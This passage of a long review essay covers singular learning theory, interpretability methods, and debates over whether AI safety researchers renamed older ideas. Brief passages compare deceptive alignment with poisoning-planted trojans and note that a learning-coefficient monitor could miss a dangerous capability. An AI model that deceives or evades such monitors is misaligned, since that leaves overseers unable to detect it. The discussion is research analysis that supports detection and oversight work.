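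The link between these stages and Watanabe's phase transitions is less well established than the shared terms suggest. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to learning from rewards. The paper says that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that stages in ordinary training are only "conjecturally related" to it.

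### Compression in larger models

Nobody knows the true *λ* of a large language model, so researchers need some other way to check the estimates. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used compression. If a network can change its weights a lot without harm, one should be able to store them less precisely. For a tolerated rise in loss of *ε*, their argument gives the number of bits needed per weight as approximately

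(*λ*/*d*) log₂(1/*ε*)

They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose makers released copies saved throughout training. For each copy, they rounded the weights to a smaller and smaller set of allowed values until the loss rose by 0.5. Copies with a higher estimated *λ* needed more values. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the relationship was close to linear over much of training (*R*² = 0.98).

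This is good evidence that the estimate measures something real, but not that the numbers are right, because an estimate that was always ten times too high would give an equally straight line. Urdshals and colleagues think the estimated and true values probably differ, and say that the estimates depend heavily on the sampling method's settings.

### An outside test

A year later, a UCLA group examined the sampling more closely in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). They studied how Pythia-1B predicts the correct closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )". They used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components, then compared each component's importance with its learning coefficient.

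At the end of training, removing a component with a higher coefficient usually changed the model's predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64 across all 144 components. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the group had not identified the circuit.

The standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. A penalty strong enough to keep the samples close made the estimate depend almost entirely on the penalty. Ji and colleagues therefore limited their samples to weights that preserved the predictions. In this region, the ordinary curvature of the loss accounted for nearly all of the estimate. Higher-order effects, which distinguish a singularity like the one in the two-weight example from an ordinary valley, typically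 contributed about 0.03%.

Statisticians used this kind of curvature, called Fisher information, long before singular learning theory existed. Ji and colleagues also found no clear division between directions that affect the loss and directions that don't. The more strongly their formula favoured low loss, the more directions it counted, so the estimate never settled on one value. The theory may still be right about the limit of infinite data, but in this model researchers would have to choose a scale to give *λ* a value.

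The estimate from the far-wandering samples still correlated (0.46) with the model's ability to keep track of the last unclosed bracket, while none of the local measurements did. It could therefore be a useful sign of development even if it is not the quantity in Watanabe's formula.

### Changing what a network learns

Murfet and George Wang have also tried to use the theory in reverse, choosing training data to produce a desired structure, which they call patterning. In *Patterning* (2026), they reweighted the training data of a small transformer to make its induction heads form earlier or later. In an artificial task with two possible algorithms, they could influence which one the network learned.

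Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model, a network that scores answers so that a language model can learn to write better ones. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers even if they are wrong. The group started with a reward model based on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They corrected it as follows:

1. Sample many weight settings near the trained ones.
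2. For each training example, check whether the settings that do badly on it also do badly on a benchmark. If so, giving the example more weight should reduce the benchmark loss.
3. Calculate the weights that should make the model better on questions where the wrong answer has the fancier style, and worse on those where the right answer does.
4. Train the model again with the new weights.

Accuracy on the first kind of question rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on questions where style favours the right answer, as the group had intended. The model relied less on style, but its overall accuracy hardly changed (66.9% to 66.4%). A more detailed target raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark by 4.3 points.

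The reweighting also made the model much worse on one category of safety questions. The group traced this to a small class of training examples and confirmed the cause by removing them. The group's weights also worked on larger and smaller versions of Gemma 2, so they apparently reflected something about the data and not just about one network.

### Skalse's criticism

By late 2023, some people on the forums believed that singular learning theory had explained why neural networks generalize. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the alignment researcher Joar Skalse argued that it had not. He accepted Watanabe's theorems but objected to the assumption that regions with a low *λ* contain the kind of simple functions that generalize.

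He offered a counterexample with 15 weights, which the replies make it possible to write out:

*f*(*x*) = *θ*₁ + *θ*₂*θ*₃*x* + *θ*₄*θ*₅*θ*₆*x*² + *θ*₇*θ*₈*θ*₉*θ*₁₀*x*³ + *θ*₁₁*θ*₁₂*θ*₁₃*θ*₁₄*θ*₁₅*x*⁴

The only training example is *f*(1) = 1. Both the constant function 1 and *x*⁴ fit it, and a person would guess the constant. Skalse thought a complicated solution like *x*⁴ would have the lower *λ*, because more of its weights could vary without changing the function.

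This particular example does not work. By Watanabe's rules, a squared product of weights, such as *w*₁²*w*₂², has *λ* = 1/2 however many weights it contains. Each of the five coefficients therefore adds 1/2, and *λ* is 5/2 for both functions. The smaller term in the free energy even slightly favours the constant.

But the objection survives, because a similar model does what Skalse wanted. Take a single weight *u* and let

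*f*(*x*) = (1 − *c*) + *cx*⁴, where *c* = 1 + *u*³

This always gives *f*(1) = 1. The function is constant at *u* = −1 and equals *x*⁴ at *u* = 0. Near *u* = 0 the cube hardly changes, so *K* grows like *u*⁶ and *λ* is 1/6. Near *u* = −1, *K* grows like (*u* + 1)² and *λ* is 1/2. The range of *u* that puts *c* within 0.001 of 1 is about 300 times wider than the range that puts it within 0.001 of 0. A Bayesian learner that started with all values of *u* equally likely would therefore favor *x*⁴, only because of how the model is written.

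Skalse concluded that a learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and on which functions its weights represent. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so they cannot explain why neural networks generalize better than other models with as many parameters.

### What the replies conceded

Murfet wasn't sure which function had the lower *λ* in Skalse's example, but he agreed that some model of this kind must exist. He answered that *λ* measures how much information a learner needs to improve weights that are already almost right, and was never meant to measure how short a function's description is.

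Murfet then split the puzzle of generalization into two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, and he thought the theory came close to answering it. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on real data. He said the theory was far from answering this, but it does reduce the question to why neural networks have a low *λ* on such data, which he considered real progress. Skalse agreed that this was relevant and said he could not have described his own criticism better.

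Murfet also accepted that some of the forum posts could mislead readers, and said he had met people who thought the theory had solved the harder question. He now saw its main promise in explaining phase transitions and the structure that emerges in networks. Skalse also thought it might help with phase transitions, as well as grokking and double descent. But the summary of a 2025 talk by Hoogland, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still makes the stronger claim that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

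Other commenters on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* tried to supply the missing link between a low *λ* and simplicity. One pointed out that when a four-neuron network learns from data generated by a three-neuron network, the spare neuron creates extra freedom and lowers *λ*. Neural networks would therefore learn more easily from data that a smaller network could have produced. Skalse replied that this comes close to assuming that the networks' bias matches the real world. That seems right, but the argument does establish something about neural networks that is false of the one-weight model above.

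Another disagreement was about the amount of data. Watanabe's formula becomes accurate as *n* goes to infinity, and Skalse said that older theory already explains generalization when data is unlimited. Murfet thought that how much data is enough would have to be settled by experiment, and he had been pleasantly surprised by how well the formula worked in small cases. Dmitry Vaintrob is more doubtful about large ones. In his later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he warns that with limited data the error could grow exponentially with the number of weights.

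### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian?

Skalse preferred another explanation, which he had helped develop. Around 2020, Chris Mingard, Skalse and colleagues compared gradient descent with Bayesian sampling. They trained networks many times on the same data and counted how often training produced each function. The functions that appeared most often were also the ones they estimated to be most probable under Bayesian sampling.

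On the forums, Skalse presented the result as half of an answer to why neural networks generalize. If training roughly amounts to picking at random from all the weight settings that fit the data, it will usually produce the functions that the most settings implement. The other half of his answer is that in neural networks these functions tend to be simple. He estimated that a function whose shortest description takes *b* bits is implemented by roughly 2⁻*ᵇ* of all settings.

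One commenter showed that this account also has a gap. A general theorem implies that no complicated function can have a large share of the parameter settings in any model with a short definition. The theorem applies to polynomials as much as to neural networks, so it can't explain why neural networks do better. It sets only an upper limit on each function's share, and many simple functions might fall far below that limit. To complete the explanation, someone would have to show that neural networks give large shares to more of the simple functions that matter in practice.

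Mingard's finding helps singular learning theory, which would explain little about ordinary training if gradient descent behaved nothing like a Bayesian. Skalse himself dismissed the common objection that the two are too different for the theory to apply. Murfet, a supporter of the theory, thought the gap between them was probably bigger than Skalse did. Another commenter urged caution because networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize even though a general solution exists. Researchers have since relied on the similarity anyway. To choose between two algorithms, *Patterning* assumes that gradient descent finds the one that the Bayesian posterior favours.

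### Mathematics, tools and warnings under the tests

The free-energy formula and *λ* came from Watanabe, and the alignment researchers deserve credit for explaining them to a new audience. The theory predicts phase transitions that people have observed in small Bayesian models, so it passes the prediction test in that setting. Hoogland's claim about generalization does badly on the deletion test. Replacing "simple" with "having a low *λ*" leaves only the claim that Bayesian learners favour solutions with a low *λ*. The further claim that such solutions generalize relies on the everyday meaning of "simple", much as Hubinger's argument from double descent did.

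The estimators are the clearest new contribution, and the group at UCLA adapted them for its own experiments. The mathematical paper *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), which derives theoretical limits on *λ* without sampling, cites the work on attention heads as a link between the theory and the internal structure of networks. Without the theory, researchers would have had little reason to expect the estimates to track how far a model can be compressed. But the UCLA results leave ordinary curvature as a strong alternative explanation for most of what the estimators measure close to the trained weights.

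Patterning passes the intervention test, because the researchers chose a change in behaviour and largely got it. It is less clear how much singular learning theory contributed to that result. The calculation in step 2 is a covariance between two losses. Physicists use the same relation to predict how a material responds to a magnetic field, and it holds for regular models as well as singular ones. *Patterning in Practice* also describes the method as closely related to influence functions, an older way of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. Comparing the two methods on the same reward model would show whether patterning adds anything.

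No one has tested the claim about dangerous capabilities in a comparable way. Researchers have found stages for harmless skills in small networks, and they knew roughly which skills to expect. In Pythia-1B, the count of constrained directions barely correlated (0.09) with the growing importance of components in the bracket circuit, because these components mostly got stronger in directions that already mattered. A monitor based on that count could miss a dangerous ability that grew in the same way, although curvature might reveal it.

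A fair test would use several training runs, some of which include data that teaches a harmful skill. One team would see only the estimates of *λ* from each stage of training and try to identify which runs were affected and when. A second team would give the same models ordinary behavioural tests. The estimates would be valuable if the first team detected the harmful training earlier than the second, without too many false alarms. Even then, they would not show which goals training tends to produce. The open research questions listed by the UK government's AI Security Institute still include which training methods and network designs favour helpful over deceptive behaviour.

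## Does renaming known ideas slow research down?

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, accused a whole community of giving new names to old ideas. He wrote on the forums that AI safety researchers working on interpretability had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. He had often heard them advise beginners to start projects instead of reading the literature. His main examples were these:

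| Safety researchers' term | Older term, according to Casper |
|---|---|
| Superposition and polysemanticity | Entanglement |
| Circuit analysis | Program synthesis |
| Contrast-consistent search | Contrastive probing |
| Deceptive alignment | Trojans |

### Two loose matches

Program synthesis means writing programs automatically, for example from examples of what they should do. Casper argued that anyone who studies circuits must first guess which program a network runs and then test the guess. The guessing is a form of program synthesis, which textbooks describe as very hard to scale. In his view, researchers had avoided this difficulty in the published successes by choosing tasks for which a person could easily write the program. He wanted safety researchers to borrow automatic methods, such as those that extract decision trees from networks. Two years later, Singh and colleagues fitted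 decision trees to the neurons of Othello-GPT.

One commenter thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word and said that solving toy problems has often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper agreed about the history of science, but replied that work on toy problems should eventually produce competitive engineering. He said six years of circuit research had shown no clear trend toward it. Another commenter pointed out that almost any scientific model could count as program synthesis, including equations for the movement of the stars.

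A trojan is a hidden behaviour of the kind attackers plant through data poisoning. Casper considered finding and removing trojans almost the same technical problem as finding and removing deception. A commenter objected that deception is a fuzzier category, because it depends on how a model reasons and need not make its behaviour wildly different. The comparison also applies only to detection, since a deliberately planted behaviour can't show what ordinary training would produce. Casper didn't call the overlap a major blind spot, since many safety researchers already worked on trojans.

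### Superposition and entanglement

The other two examples are closer matches. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that a good representation should "disentangle the factors of variation" in its data. In a network that generates pictures of faces, for example, one number might control the lighting and another the angle of the head. Researchers then spent a decade developing ways to train such networks. Meanwhile, safety researchers called a neuron polysemantic if it responded to several unrelated things, and suggested that this happens because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

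Even the word "superposition" wasn't new. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used it in 2016 to describe the vectors of words with several meanings. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) credits that work as substantial early evidence for the phenomenon. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say the idea isn't novel and trace it to neuroscience and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has components. Casper acknowledged that their paper discussed earlier research much more thoroughly than the 2017 and 2020 posts that started this line of work.

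Their contribution was to show when superposition happens. The smallest case has two features and room for one number. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, and has a strength between 0 and 1 when present, with all strengths equally likely. The network can store the first feature and always guess the average for the second. Or it can store the first minus the second, and read a positive number as the first feature and a negative one as the second. This works perfectly unless both are present. If their strengths are 0.8 and 0.5, the network stores 0.3, so it underestimates the first and misses the second. The average squared errors are

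*p*/3 − *p*²/4 for storing one feature

*p*²/3 for storing both

| How often each feature is present | Error, storing one | Error, storing both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 5% of the time | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

Storing both is better if *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so a network loses little by storing them together.

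Elhage's team found the same trade-off in trained networks. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The arrangements changed abruptly. A different network with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which showed that networks can calculate with packed features as well as store them.

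Groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated parts of the work before it came out. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution for the case of two features and one number, leaving out bias terms. He also found an arrangement the team hadn't expected, in which both features push the number in the same direction.

So Casper is half right to equate the old and new terms. "Polysemantic" largely renames "entangled", but "superposition" names one possible cause. Suppose one neuron computes *a* + *b* and another computes *a* − *b*. Both neurons respond to both features, so they are entangled, or polysemantic. But there are two neurons for two features, and half the sum of the neurons gives *a* exactly, so nothing is in superposition. The difference matters in practice. Choosing new axes is enough to separate *a* and *b* here, but if two neurons represented five features, no choice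 of two axes could separate them.

The two groups of researchers also made different assumptions. Elhage and colleagues note that disentanglement researchers often assume that a few important variables explain the data, whereas superposition matters most when there are many rare ones. They suggest that superposition may be a major reason why disentanglement is hard. People who had worked on disentanglement for ten years could have tested this, but the different name made them less likely to hear of it.

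Researchers have used the newer idea, superposition, heavily. It motivated sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites work on superposition at two of the main machine-learning conferences in 2026, including a paper on how interference between packed features leaves networks open to attack. Elhage's team had already found preliminary evidence of this link. The theory has also become more complicated because, as *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out, some features seem to occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction.

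### Finding truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search comes from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a language model represents as true, even if its output is false and nobody knows the right answer. The method works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
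2. Record the model's activations for both. Then subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements from the first and the average for all the "No" statements from the second, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to give each statement a probability of being true, without telling it any answers.

If *p* is the probability for "Yes" and *q* the one for "No", training minimizes

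(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is smaller when the probe is more confident. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 gets a loss of 0.05, while one that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25.

On average, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias toward one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7%. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the output from 80.4% to 70.9% but didn't lower the probe's accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prompt full of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

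Casper thought the approach of Burns's group was promising and called his complaints nitpicks. He would have named it contrastive probing, and he criticised the paper for ignoring the literature on probes. As a precedent for probing without labels, he cited *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021), which mapped the activations in image classifiers and found, for instance, that one network separated two kinds of bag in its early layers and merged them later. But Hoyt and Owen didn't use paired statements or language models, and they weren't trying to find out what a network represents as true. The method of Burns's group was therefore new, though it belonged to a known family of probing methods.

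The missing literature mattered more for the method's weaknesses. Language researchers already knew that a probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, and in 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing probes on arbitrary labels. A year after the method appeared, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran a similar check in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They first proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can give a perfect loss. For example, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 and 0 for questions containing the letter "e", and 0 and 1 for the others. The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them.

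Their experiments showed that it can. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes had learned to perfectly distinguish prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned the opinion of the film held by someone called Alice, and the probes learned to classify prompts by her opinion.

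Burns's group had also tried an ordinary statistical method, which looks for the direction in which the paired activations differ most. It scored 70.1%, only about a point below the full method. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the paired statements account for much of the accuracy and that the consistency rule may matter little. "Contrastive probing" was therefore the more accurate name, because it leaves out the consistency rule, which hardly helped. "Latent knowledge" was also misleading, because it implied that the probe had found what the model knows when it might have found what Alice thinks.

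The new name probably caused little delay here. There is no evidence that the older literature would have led Burns's group to test their probe with irrelevant words, and other alignment researchers found the problem within a year. Later work, such as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), tries to fix the method by removing other prominent features before training the probe.

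### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

A reader of Casper's post added another example. He thought causal scrubbing, a way to test hypotheses about what a network computes that researchers at Redwood Research had recently published, resembled causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and his colleagues at Stanford had been developing since 2020. One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing replied that they knew Geiger's work well and considered their own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite his.

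Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component holds the sum of the first two. Both methods run the network on one input and replace that component's activations with those from a second input, but they choose the second input differently.

- In Geiger's method, one might run the network on 2 + 3 + 4 and paste in the component from 5 + 1 + 9. According to the hypothesis, the component now holds 6, so the answer should change from 9 to 10.
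- In causal scrubbing, one pastes only from inputs for which the component should hold the same value, such as 1 + 4 + 7. The answer should stay at 9.

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, June 2023) shows where causal scrubbing and Geiger's method disagree. Causal scrubbing always accepts the empty hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every step, because that hypothesis allows no swaps. Geiger's method can reject it. But causal scrubbing treats every path through the network as separate, so it can mix more inputs in a single test and catch some errors that Geiger's method misses. Treating paths separately can make computing time grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

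Redwood's method was therefore more than a new name, though both groups used the same central operation under different terms. Jenner and colleagues thought that the differences between the methods were largely historical accidents and that researchers could combine their parts. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), by Geiger's group, had already presented circuit explanations as a special case of causal abstraction, and its final version also covers causal scrubbing. The main effect of the missing citation was that other people had to spend time working out how the two methods were related.

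### How one word came to divide a field

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how the groups became separate. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he was studying image classifiers. Most interpretability research on images at the time highlighted the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer, and many people had begun to doubt those methods. Olah wanted a name that would distinguish them from the study of the algorithm inside the network, which was new in computer vision.

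Around 2021, Olah and others moved on to language models and kept calling their work "mechanistic interpretability". But natural language processing researchers had been studying the insides of their models since at least 2016, by probing layers, tracing the roles of single neurons and attention heads, and in some cases editing activations to test their conclusions. They had also held a popular annual workshop since 2018. The word "mechanistic", which had once marked a real difference in method, now mainly showed which social circle a researcher belonged to.

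Nanda's guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two academic groups, including Geiger's, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Popular tutorials made such mistakes more likely by starting their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Patching led Nanda to the neuron behind his reanalysis of Othello-GPT, so one of the best results to come from the forums depended on a tool that academics had introduced.

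Many language researchers, in turn, didn't know that a second community was growing on forums and chat servers. Language researchers had described individual attention heads, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with explaining how pairs of heads work together, as in the induction heads that continue repeated text. The newcomers also brought money, students and public interest. Academics who had struggled to find an audience began to call their own work mechanistic.

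### How separate are the groups?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives several reasons why safety researchers built their own institutions. Until recently, most academics thought concern about existential risk was a fringe interest. Safety researchers who expected very powerful AI within a few years didn't want to wait months for a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in academic venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

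According to the article, people who share offices, funders and friends may mistake agreement for evidence. The article relies on interviews and examples, so it can't show how common this is. Transformer discloses that its main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

The closest thing to a measurement is in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences into AI safety and AI ethics, associating safety with control and catastrophic risk, and ethics with fairness and present harms. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the two.

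These figures don't settle Casper's complaint. Roytburg and Miller counted shared authorship rather than citations, and left out forum posts and preprints. They also compared different groups from Casper, whose two groups both study how networks work. The division they measured may also be less sharp than it sounds, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists.

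*From Insights to Actions* (2024) analyzes a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers built around two main language processing conferences. Interpretability research was central to that graph, and researchers in other areas of language processing cited it often. If safety researchers overlooked this work, obscurity was not the reason. But the study doesn't count how often safety researchers cited it. It also mentions earlier research that found language processing as a whole had become more insular over time, so insularity is not a fault of safety researchers alone.

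The clearest measured harm from the vocabulary is small, and it is that relevant papers become harder to find. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes searching academic databases for "mechanistic interpretability". The search returned unrelated papers from other sciences and missed relevant ones that didn't use the phrase. One large database returned only 24 papers. A newcomer who relied on that search would miss much of the field.

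### What did the new names cost?

One commenter saw nothing necessarily wrong with two groups studying the same idea under different names. Casper answered that the terminology had confused and limited him personally, and that disentanglement research had produced useful methods for building interpretable networks while the safety community had not. The commenter replied that groups within one community often use different words for the same thing, and that their different perspectives can be useful. The commenter thought it was worse when a group is cut off and wastes effort because it doesn't know what others have done. As evidence of that, the commenter wanted an example of someone claiming a result as new when an earlier paper already contained it. Another reader defended reframing in general. Casper agreed that it can help, but saw no sign that it had in these cases.

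None of his examples fully meets the commenter's standard. Elhage's team measured something that the disentanglement literature had not, Burns's method had no close precedent, and causal scrubbing gives different results from Geiger's tests. The examples do show harm from missing citations, because readers have to work out the connections themselves and the wrong people get credit. But these are only the cases somebody noticed. If a student spent a year repeating an old experiment because the earlier paper used a different word, there might be no published record of it.

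Much of the benefit came from the people, not their vocabulary. They could have studied pairs of attention heads and brought in the same funding while calling their work interpretability and citing the language researchers. A new name may have helped recruit them, since a field that looks new can attract students who would not have joined an established one, but nobody has measured that effect either.

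The separation has weakened since 2023. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites both the disentanglement literature and work on sparse autoencoders. Geiger and Nanda helped organise the same workshop in 2024, and the researchers behind the Othello-GPT papers had already worked together the year before. In September 2025 an academic journal published the survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper and Nanda. The survey discusses contrast-consistent search in its section on probes.
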